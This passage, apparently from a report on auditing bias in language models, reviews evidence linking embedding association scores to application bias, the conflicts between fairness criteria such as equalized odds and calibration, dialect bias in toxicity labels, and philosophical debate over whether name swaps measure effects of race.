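The best-known test of the link used simple word embeddings (word2vec and fastText) and small applications that are now long out of date. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made the embeddings more or less stereotyped and checked whether applications built on them changed accordingly. One method was to remove less than 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that either fit a stereotype or went against it. The other was to adjust finished embeddings, for example by moving "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together.

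After each change, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recalculated WEAT, trained an application on the new embeddings and compared its errors between groups. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as one where a physician hires a secretary "because she was overwhelmed". The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. In the pronoun task, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the application's bias when it used word2vec, but not when it used fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gap in detection rates when the researchers adjusted the finished embeddings, but a negative one when they removed training text. Neither Spanish test showed a positive correlation overall.

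The choice of embedding could reverse the gap. Before any alterations, the English detector built on fastText was 10 points more precise for hate speech against men than against women, meaning a larger share of what it flagged was actually hateful. The detector built on word2vec was 4 points less precise for hate speech against men.

One objection is that WEAT and the applications involved different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the applications' own test data. Correlations for pronouns rose to moderate or high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an earlier experiment that had found a strong correlation between an association metric and bias in an application, using the same dataset for both. When it measured the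 metric on another dataset, the association scores explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias. Association scores seem to predict behavior best when they are measured on nearly the same material as the application, in which case it may be as easy to test the application itself.

Delobelle and colleagues compared association metrics with bias in applications for five models from the BERT family. One application predicted people's occupations from their biographies, and they measured its bias as the difference in true positive rates between men and women. Some association metrics correlated strongly with this gap, but CrowS-Pairs was only weakly related to two of the three application measures. They found no tangible evidence of a general link, though with only five models they could have missed a moderate one.

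Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) compared a larger set of 13 models from the same era in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. They used three metrics to measure the link between gender and occupations. They also tested how well each model performed for men and women by checking how often its top prediction for a missing word matched the word that people of each sex had chosen. RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one association metric, but its performance gap between men and women was among the smallest.

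The association metrics also conflicted with each other. For ALBERT-base, one showed a significant skew toward women and another showed a significant one toward men, using the same list of 60 occupation words. Cabello and colleagues conclude that association and fairness are uncorrelated, but published only the signs of the correlations, so readers cannot tell how close to zero they were.

Their thought experiment shows why the link might fail. People from all parts of a country write reviews, and southerners use "northern" as an insult. A program that labels reviews as positive or negative therefore learns to treat "northern" as a negative word. Removing that association doesn't help northerners, who never use the word in their own reviews, and it makes the program worse at understanding southerners. In general, correcting how a model represents a group helps that group as users only if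 its members write about the group more than other people do, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues review evidence that people often write more about other groups than their own. The argument applies only to users, so a northerner described in somebody else's review could still benefit from the correction.

### Recent evidence

Felkner, Lim and May (2025) asked in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* whether two tests give the same result on stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey. The first test compares sentence probabilities, as CrowS-Pairs does. In the second, the model is given a statement such as "James is queer" and must classify whether it follows that James is a danger to children. The right answer is always that the first statement neither supports nor contradicts the second.

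The models were again old ones, including BERT and RoBERTa. Some had extra training on news articles or tweets to reduce their bias. The probability scores explained at most 33% of the variation in the entailment scores. In one version of BERT, extra training on news lowered the probability score from 70.7 to 58.5, closer to the ideal of 50, but raised the entailment score from 63.2 to 79.5. Entailment is not necessarily the better test, because Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning its results into a score and few of them agreed closely.

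Abdullah X tests newer models, using surnames as a sign of social class in Chile. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 points among outcomes such as more and less prestigious universities, given only a surname. Seven of the eight gave significantly more high-status points to surnames linked to the Chilean elite than to common surnames, with a difference of 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight also gave elite surnames more of these points than rare surnames without elite links, so rarity cannot explain the result.

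In a swap test, the same models then scored 192 invented people for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed between versions. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Only Llama 4 Maverick gave elite names a statistically detectable advantage, which was small. That model's association was the weakest of the seven significant ones.

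Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence about whether the two are related. The result for Gemini is more informative. It had a very strong association but almost no effect on decisions, which shows that a strong association does not guarantee an effect on decisions. The setting may partly explain the small effect, since every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence. A surname might matter more in a decision based on less evidence.

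Abdullah X also repeated the association test with an option to say that a surname was not enough to judge by. Four models always chose that option, although three of them had significantly favored elite surnames over common ones when they had to divide the points. As in the models that Jeong and colleagues tested, the association could remain even when a model abstained.

### Harm and early warning

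Associations can matter even if they never affect a decision. Nangia and colleagues argue that stereotyping language spreads false beliefs about disadvantaged groups and entrenches inequality. A story generator that always makes the nurse a woman could do this, even though it makes no decisions about people. Cabello and colleagues likewise see reducing associations as a way to prevent stereotyped text. But an auditor who wants to show that a product generates such text should collect and rate its output, because CrowS-Pairs shows only which of two sentences is more likely, and the model may be extremely unlikely to generate either.

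Association scores can also describe the text that a model learned from. In *Thesis Distillation*, Elsafoury (2023) measured how close words for women, LGBTQ people and non-white people were to swear words in 15 sets of embeddings. The scores correlated positively with the percentage of each group that reported online hate in a survey. Three groups are too few to establish much, but the result fits the view of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models but consider it useful for studying bias in human writing.

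Felkner and colleagues point out that a developer choosing between several models usually cannot build a finished application on each one to compare their biases. As an early warning, a quick association test could help the developer decide which stereotypes to examine first. They recommend combining it with entailment tests and tests of the application.

A low WEAT score is much less useful, because it can miss a gap in an application's performance. In the 2024 reanalysis of pronoun resolution, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still corresponded to a gap of about 0.1 in the application's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

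## Comparing outcomes between groups in real data

The most direct way to learn how an application treats different groups is to run it on real inputs and count the outcomes for each group. The gap between groups is easy to calculate but can be hard to interpret, because there are several rates to compare and the records may be faulty.

### Running the comparison

The auditor first collects inputs like those the system receives in use, such as last year's applications for a job. A random sample is best, since a set of complaints or flagged comments would leave out most of the people the system dealt with. Each input needs a group label, ideally one the person reported. An audit of errors also needs a correct answer for each input from a source other than the model, such as recruiters' independent judgments of who was qualified. The auditor then runs the model with the version, prompt and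 settings named in the claim, and calculates each group's rate and the difference between the rates.

The difference should come with an interval that shows how much of it could be chance. Suppose a model shortlists 160 of 200 qualified men (80%) and 35 of 50 qualified women (70%). The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.071

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so with an observed gap of 10 points, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 24 points in favor of men to 4 points in favor of women. With four times as many people in each group, the interval would run from 3 to 17 points, and the auditor could rule out a gap of zero.

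### Which rates to compare

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(selected | group 1) = P(selected | group 2)

New York's impact ratio measures departures from this standard. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a company could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. They proposed equalized odds, which compares people who have the same correct answer:

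P(selected | qualified, group 1) = P(selected | qualified, group 2)

P(selected | unqualified, group 1) = P(selected | unqualified, group 2)

The first line requires equal true positive rates, and the second requires equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues call the first line on its own "equal opportunity". The true positive rate gap measures how far a model departs from it:

TPR gap = P(selected | qualified, group 1) − P(selected | qualified, group 2)

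Calibration starts from the model's score and looks at how people with that score turned out. For every score s:

P(qualified | score s, group 1) = P(qualified | score s, group 2)

Some definitions also require the score to equal the probability that a person is qualified, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. For a yes-or-no decision, the matching quantity is precision, the share of selected people who are qualified.

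### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. The base rate, meaning the share who are qualified, is 50% in group 1 and 25% in group 2. A screener satisfies equalized odds because its true positive rate is 0.8 and its false positive rate is 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 200 |
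| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The screener fails demographic parity, and its selection rates have a ratio of 0.70, below the 0.8 of the "80% rule" in American legal writing. The reason is in the formula for the selection rate:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The screener would then select qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

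The precision differs too, so a "yes" from this screener is weaker evidence of being qualified for people in group 2. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links precision to the error rates. With p for the base rate, the equation is:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

To raise group 2's precision to 0.80 while keeping its true positive rate at 0.8, the screener would have to lower group 2's false positive rate to 0.067. Unqualified people in group 1 would then be three times as likely to be shortlisted as unqualified people in group 2.

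Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores US defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The software's maker replied that defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision could not also have equal error rates.

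Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, no score can meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated within each group, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people have the same average score in both groups. A score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to human decision-makers. Even perfect prediction would not achieve demographic parity, since a perfect screener would select 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2.

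The choice of fairness criterion can also reduce a lender's profits. Hardt and colleagues calculated profits from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a loan is profitable when the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% for equal true positive rates, 80.2% for equalized odds and 69.8% for demographic parity.

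An auditor has to choose a criterion that fits the alleged harm. For example, if the complaint is that a filter removes harmless posts, the auditor can compare false positive rates. If nobody can reliably tell who is qualified, selection rates may be the only rates worth calculating.

### Occupations in online biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built what became a standard dataset for this kind of audit. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They removed the opening sentence, which named the person's occupation, and trained three types of classifier to predict the occupation from the remaining text. The simplest used only which words appeared, the second used word embeddings, and the third used a neural network.

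The word-based classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons and 11.6% of those it recognized, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would have seen proportionally fewer women than there were. Across occupations, the larger the share of women, the higher the true positive rate for women relative to men, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers.

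De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training. Accuracy stayed about the same. The gaps shrank but remained large for some occupations, and their correlation with the share of women in each occupation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. The remaining gap for surgeons, for example, may arise because men and women describe themselves differently or because they specialize in different kinds of surgery, and the gap alone does not show which explanation is right. Guessing an occupation is a much simpler task than choosing whom to hire, so the results show a risk for recruitment software but don't measure its effect on careers.

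### Dialect and toxicity labels

A comment filter learns from people's labels what counts as toxic. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used sets of labeled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller set and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

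They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on tweets that were not in its training data. The comparison group was tweets in "white-aligned" English, the program's category for language associated with white users.

| Training data | Wrong label | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger set | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

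Overall accuracy alone would have given the opposite impression, because the classifier trained on the smaller set was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones. It wrongly flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets with a label other than "offensive". That error rate and the 94.3% accuracy together imply that such tweets made up at most about one in eight of the AAE test tweets, so the errors hardly affected the total.

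Because these results relied on inferred dialect, Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors. Nobody had labeled these tweets for toxicity, and Sap and colleagues say they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

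They also ran an experiment on labeling, with 1,351 tweets and separate groups of crowdworkers. Workers rated whether anyone could find a tweet offensive, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). Those who saw only the text gave AAE tweets an average of 0.55. The average was 0.44 both for workers who were told the tweet's likely dialect and for those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the experiment shows that the labels depended partly on what annotators knew about the author. A classifier trained on such labels learns from those judgments.

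Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five datasets. All of the classifiers tended to flag AAE tweets as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English.

### What newer models show

Large language models can label text without special training, but they still show gaps between groups. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 correctly identified the occupations of 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men in a small version of the biography dataset. The gaps within occupations were much larger, with a root-mean-square of 28.5 points. Squaring each occupation's gap before averaging keeps gaps in opposite directions from canceling out, but it does the same for chance errors, which could account for part of the 28.5 points in a small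 dataset. Name swaps suggest that gender itself has some effect. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found that four models had higher true positive rates when a name's gender matched the occupation's stereotype.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) ran 16 small open models on 30,000 of the biographies and compared the mix of occupations that each model predicted for men and women. The average gap was about 10 points wider than the smallest, so the choice of model matters. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A classifier that predicted "professor" for everyone would have no gap, while a perfect classifier would have one because men and women in the dataset have different occupations.

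Dialect still affects how newer models rate toxicity. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on messages written in both AAE and standard English. Eighteen called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 points. The test used only 20 pairs of messages, but the two messages in each pair had the same content, so differences in content cannot explain the result.

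For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate, and they missed hate speech that used coded language.

### Confounders and faulty labels

Error rates can differ between groups because one group has more of the cases that are hard to judge in any group. Suppose a screener recognizes 90% of qualified applicants with long résumés and 60% of those with short ones, regardless of sex. If 80% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women submit long résumés, the true positive rate is 84% for men and 75% for women. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even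 the most accurate possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose data differ in such ways.

They recommend adding a weighted comparison. The auditor would give more weight to women with long résumés until the mix of lengths matched the men's. The women's rate would then rise to 84%, closing the 9-point gap, but the auditor would still have to decide whether to hold résumé length fixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn in which women described their accomplishments more modestly than men and used the free-form fields less. If being a woman affects how much someone writes, length is a mediator, and weighting hides part of the disadvantage.

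Faulty labels are harder to detect because the auditor uses them to count errors. A filter that perfectly reproduced the annotators' prejudice would have no measured errors. Suppose annotators label 1,000 AAE tweets harmless and a filter flags 460 of them, for a measured false positive rate of 46%. If the annotators also mislabel another 100 harmless tweets as offensive, and the filter flags all of those, the audit counts 100 wrong decisions as correct. The real rate is 560 out of 1,100, or 51%.

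Choosing different annotators can change the result. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the main finding of *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) was that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Törnberg warns that checking a model's labels against a small sample of human ones is unlikely to reveal this kind of bias.

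An auditor who can't get better labels can still calculate how much the faults could matter. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a method in which the auditor draws a causal graph of how the data differ from the population of interest, chooses a value for the strength of the bias, and calculates how far the gap could move. A simple version would be to repeat the tweet calculation assuming 50, 100 and 200 mislabeled tweets.

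### Missing people and uncertain groups

Employers usually learn who is good at a job only from the people they hire. If earlier recruiters were stricter with one group, an audit based on those records can reverse the real gap between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified, and 40 of each have outstanding résumés. A new screener recognizes everyone with an outstanding résumé, half of the other qualified men, and none of the other qualified women. Its true positive rate is 70% for men and 40% for women. But if earlier recruiters hired all the qualified men and only the outstanding women, the audit would find rates of 70% for men and 100% for women, because the screener recognizes all 40 qualified women in the records. Pfohl and colleagues warn that in such samples, both simple group comparisons and more refined statistical tests may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit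 assumptions about how people got into the data.

Group labels can also be wrong. The program that Sap and colleagues used learned its dialect categories from 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race. Its estimates correlated at only 0.21 with writers' self-reported race, partly because many African Americans do not write in AAE, or do so only sometimes. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used the same program.

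Random mistakes in group labels make a gap look smaller. If a filter flags 30% of posts from one group and 10% from another group of the same size, and a fifth of each group has the wrong label, the measured rates are 26% and 14%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 12. Mistakes related to the outcome can make the gap look larger. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) raises the possibility that the dialect program relies on the same negative word associations as toxicity filters. If it assigned white authors' tweets to AAE because they contained swear words, it would exaggerate the gap between dialects. Collecting self-reported race avoids both problems, though people who choose to report it may differ from those who do not.

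Rates measured on small groups are noisy. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* uses a census dataset in which the smallest of five racial groups makes up 3.6% of the records. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain about 36 members of that group, so a selection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Reporting only the largest gap between any two groups makes the problem worse, because the smallest groups tend to produce the most extreme estimates by chance. Deliberately sampling more people from small groups would reduce the noise.

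### Different distributions of risk

Error rates can differ between groups even when a screener applies one standard to everyone and its scores are accurate. Suppose it gives each applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of being qualified, these chances are correct in both groups, and it shortlists those with an 80% chance. Group 1 has 500 applicants at each level. Group 2 has 200 at 80% and 800 at 20%.

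| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 320 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points because more of group 2's qualified applicants have applications that look weak. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues for this reason that error rates are a poor guide to whether decisions are fair. It also notes that making predictions less accurate for a group can lower its false positive rate without treating the group better.

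Hardt and colleagues give a reason to care about the gap anyway. Group 2's applicants may look unpromising because the screener lacks information that would identify the qualified ones. Requiring equal true positive rates shifts the harm caused by this missing information from the qualified people the employer overlooks to the employer itself, which then has an incentive to collect better information. The 30-point gap is therefore a good reason to examine what information the screener uses, but weak evidence that the screener holds group 2 to a harsher standard.

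### Two worlds with identical data

Even with correct labels, a complete sample and unlimited data, we cannot tell from a gap between groups what caused it. Hardt and colleagues proved this by constructing two hypothetical worlds with different causes but identical records. In both, a lender scores members of two equally large groups, and 88% of group 1 and 12% of group 2 repay their loans.

In the first world, a person's group is linked directly to repayment. The lender also sees the person's financial activity, which averages +1 among people who repay and −1 among those who don't, with the same random variation in both groups. The most accurate score adds 1 to this number for members of group 1 and subtracts 1 for members of group 2, so two people with identical finances get different scores if they belong to different groups.

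In the second world, repayment depends only on wealth, and the groups differ in wealth. The chance of repaying is 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × wealth)), so wealth itself is the most accurate score. The lender never uses group membership.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that, for each combination of group and repayment, the scores have the same distribution in both worlds. The scores in group 1 average 2 among people who repay and 0 among those who don't, and the averages in group 2 are 0 and −2. Any measure calculated from group, score and repayment therefore has the same value in both worlds. This includes every criterion defined above, even though many people would object to the first lender's method and accept the second's. Adding the other features to the records does not let an auditor tell the two worlds apart unless the auditor knows what the features mean or makes assumptions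 about what causes what.

The proof covers measures calculated from existing records. An auditor who can run the scoring program could change only the group in its inputs. The score would then change by 2 points in the first world and stay the same in the second. But that experiment would not show why the groups differ in wealth.

*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) notes that results like this have convinced many researchers that fairness requires causal reasoning, but warns that a mistaken causal model can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Hardt and colleagues recommend using group gaps to find problems that need investigation, and do not regard either a gap or its absence as proof.

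### What group gaps do well

An auditor can measure a gap between groups without a theory of what caused it. For example, they can count how many men and women a screener shortlists without deciding whether college is a confounder or a mediator, so people who disagree about the cause can still agree on the count.

The gap in true positive rates also includes the combined effect of proxies that nobody thought to list. After De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names, pronouns and titles, a program could still predict the gender of a biography's subject correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, when chance was 50%. The most informative remaining words included "husband", "mother" and "women", and the neural network that predicted occupations put more attention weight on "women" after the removal. Many other words had weaker links to gender, and deleting them all would not have been feasible.

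Group gaps also describe the outcomes people receive. If a filter removes more harmless posts by African American users, those users lose the posts whether the filter reacted to dialect, topic or slang. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of selection and showed that such losses can accumulate when one system's output becomes another's input. With the word-based classifier's rates for surgeons, one round lowers the share of women from 14.6% to 11.6%, and a second round at the same rates would lower it to about 9%.

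## Choosing what to change: a name, a dialect or a person's race

Measuring bias causally requires changing something and measuring how the model's output changes. Nobody can change an applicant's race, so an auditor of a language model changes a piece of text instead. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether any resulting difference can count as an effect of race or sex. Their disagreement matters for which cue an auditor should choose and how to describe the findings. Most of the debate is about race in the United States, but much of it also applies to sex.

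### Why race is unlike a drug

In a drug trial, any patient could receive either the drug or a placebo, and chance decides which. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin argued that only something that could be given or withheld like this can be a cause, under the slogan "No causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, divides the case against race as a cause into two objections. The first is that nobody can assign a person a new race partway through life. The second is that race comes before nearly everything else about a person, including schooling, income and manner of speaking, so a researcher who holds these mediators fixed removes part of any effect of race.

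The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup and gets a free newspaper from a shop and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral. The sketch compares how people treat the same man with and without a disguise, not how they would have treated him if he had been born white.

Other writers consider the slogan too strict. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, yet everyone understands what such an experiment would look like. With race, there are too many possible experiments. A researcher could imagine changing a fetus's genes, an adult's appearance, an employer's beliefs about an applicant, or the racial inequality of a whole society. Each change would have different effects, and most of these changes wouldn't help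 a woman understand why she lost a job last week. For example, if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, she might never have applied for that job.

### What the decision-maker perceives

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying perceptions of race instead of race itself. In a hiring experiment, the subject is the employer, and the treatment is the employer's belief about the applicant's race. A researcher can vary that belief by sending résumés with different names. The treatment begins when the employer first perceives the applicant's race. Schooling and work history come before that, so the researcher can hold them fixed without hiding any of the effect.

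Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, explains that this solution works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened earlier. The law usually excuses employers for other people's discrimination, even when that discrimination left some applicants with less education. But we might not excuse a university that gives women's sports teams less money because its female students show less interest in sports, since stereotypes probably shaped that interest.

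Timing also determines what a researcher should not hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 case in which a federal judge rejected an analysis of 20,059 traffic stops in North Carolina, partly because it did not account for factors such as how drivers reacted to the police. The deputies had already seen the drivers by then, so prejudice could have affected both the encounter and what the deputies recorded about it. Holding those records fixed could therefore have hidden discrimination.

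The same mistake is possible with a language model. Gaebler and colleagues had models summarize each teaching application before rating it. If the prompt for the summary includes the applicant's name, the name may make the summary less favorable. An auditor who compared only applicants with equally good summaries would miss that part of the effect. It is safer to hold the applicant's materials fixed and let everything the model writes vary.

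### Race as a bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race is a collection of elements, some of which researchers can study separately. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples of these elements. According to Kohler-Hausmann, Sen and Wasow recommend working with traits that correlate strongly with race but can change, such as names and dialects. They also prefer to call the treatment a signal of race, because an experimenter controls what people are shown but not what they perceive.

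On this view, tests that use different cues can give different results. If a screener ignores names but gives lower scores to applicants who write in African American English (AAE), the auditor has tested two elements and found an effect for one.

Weinberger objects that the bundle theory does not explain why an experimenter picks some names and not others. Replacing "Emily" with "Sarah" changes the name but gives an employer no new information about race. A swap is useful only when it changes that information, so Weinberger treats names as signals of race and not as parts of it.

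### When the rest of the résumé changes meaning

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would hold even if experimenters could control perceptions perfectly. She is a social constructivist about race, meaning she thinks racial categories came from slavery, segregation, immigration law and other social practices rather than from biology. If these social facts make race what it is, an experimenter cannot remove them and still expect to find an effect of race alone.

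Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the argument by distinguishing what causes something from what makes it up. A thrown rock causes a window to break. The rock and the window exist separately, and the throw comes first. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule, which is no longer water if one hydrogen atom is removed. They think social categories are more like the molecule. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass help make Catholicism what it is, so it is unclear what effect being Catholic would have apart from all such beliefs and practices.

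Causal models usually assume modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one link in the model without changing the others. In a model of graduate admissions, for example, sex might affect which department people apply to, and both might affect who gets in. The researcher could hold the department fixed to find the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that society's association of math with men is part of what sex means. If women and men applied to math departments equally often, being a woman would mean something different, and the direct effect of sex might change too.

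They also ask why discrimination by sex is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but no law against this is needed. That would change if society began steering people with attached earlobes away from math. The wrong of sex discrimination depends on how society treats people more widely, which a model with an isolated "sex" variable leaves out.

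Identical credentials on test résumés may not mean the same thing for applicants of different races. Kohler-Hausmann imagines giving a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma. Because segregation and neglect left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, an employer may assume that the Black applicant learned less. A researcher could name a well-known, mostly white school for both, but the employer might then make other assumptions about the Black applicant, such as that affirmative action helped them.

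*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) extends the objection to perceived race. Suppose a prosecutor reads that two people, one Black and one white, were arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The location may seem unremarkable for the Black person and surprising for the white one. The files then match on location but differ in how surprising that location seems, so someone has to decide which similarity matters. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider this a moral decision that researchers often present as a statistical one.

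Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what theory of race would make sense of the claim that a university would have admitted Nora had she not been Latina. Skeptics believe races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. For constructivists, it may make no sense to change Nora's race while keeping everything else about her the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart suspect the claim makes sense only if race is a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They do not think it helps to use perceived race instead, because people do not all perceive race in the same way. They recommend that anyone who makes such a claim first state what they take race to be, which facts about the person stay fixed and why, and whether those choices could do harm.

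### Testing a status through its signals

Weinberger accepts that race may be a social construct but denies that this rules out experiments. He borrows Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. An experimenter could give a Non-Royal a cape and a stick and watch how other people respond. This would show whether people on that sidewalk treat Royals differently, though not what royalty is or how it arose. The test works because people take the cape as a reliable sign of status. Similarly, a résumé experiment can test for an effect of race by varying the name, even though the applicant's race never changes.

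Weinberger illustrates the limits of this approach with a restaging of the first presidential debate of 2016. A man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, and both copied the original words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. People may judge a smile differently on a man, so this reaction does not show that voters were free of bias against women. A better test would adjust the smile, then perhaps other gestures, until almost nothing was left to hold fixed. Weinberger concludes that causal tests make most sense where isolated signals carry the information, as on a paper résumé, and least where gender or race affects how people interpret almost everything.

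A language model that screens résumés is one of the easier cases, because it receives only text and the auditor controls all of it. A long conversation with a chatbot is harder, because a user's topics, jokes and phrasing may all suggest who they are.

A name swap is still a valid test despite Kohler-Hausmann's point about credentials, but the point affects how to describe the result. If a model screening résumés gives the same diploma less weight under a Black name, the score falls and the test detects it. The measured effect then includes the change in how the model interprets the diploma, and it might be smaller or larger on a résumé with different qualifications.

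### What each view lets an auditor conclude

Suppose that replacing "Greg Baker" with "Jamal Jones" lowers a screener's shortlist rate by three percentage points. Everyone in this debate could accept that number but interpret it differently. A follower of Holland would call it an effect of the name. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, it would be an effect of perceived race on this one decision, leaving out any earlier disadvantage. Under Sen and Wasow's, it would be an effect of one element of race. For Weinberger, it would be an effect of race through one signal, provided that the signal is reliable.

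Kohler-Hausmann also accepts such experiments as evidence of discrimination, but thinks the conclusion depends on the moral premise that applicants with these records deserve the same answer whatever their race. In their 2024 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not challenge the normative conclusions of much of this research. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes are often not met for race. An auditor could follow that advice and still report the effect of changing the name.

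Under any of these views, an auditor cannot conclude from the swap alone that the screener would have shortlisted Jamal if he had been born white. The safest approach is to report which cue changed and argue separately for any claim about race itself. That argument depends on how well the cue represents the group.

### What a name signals

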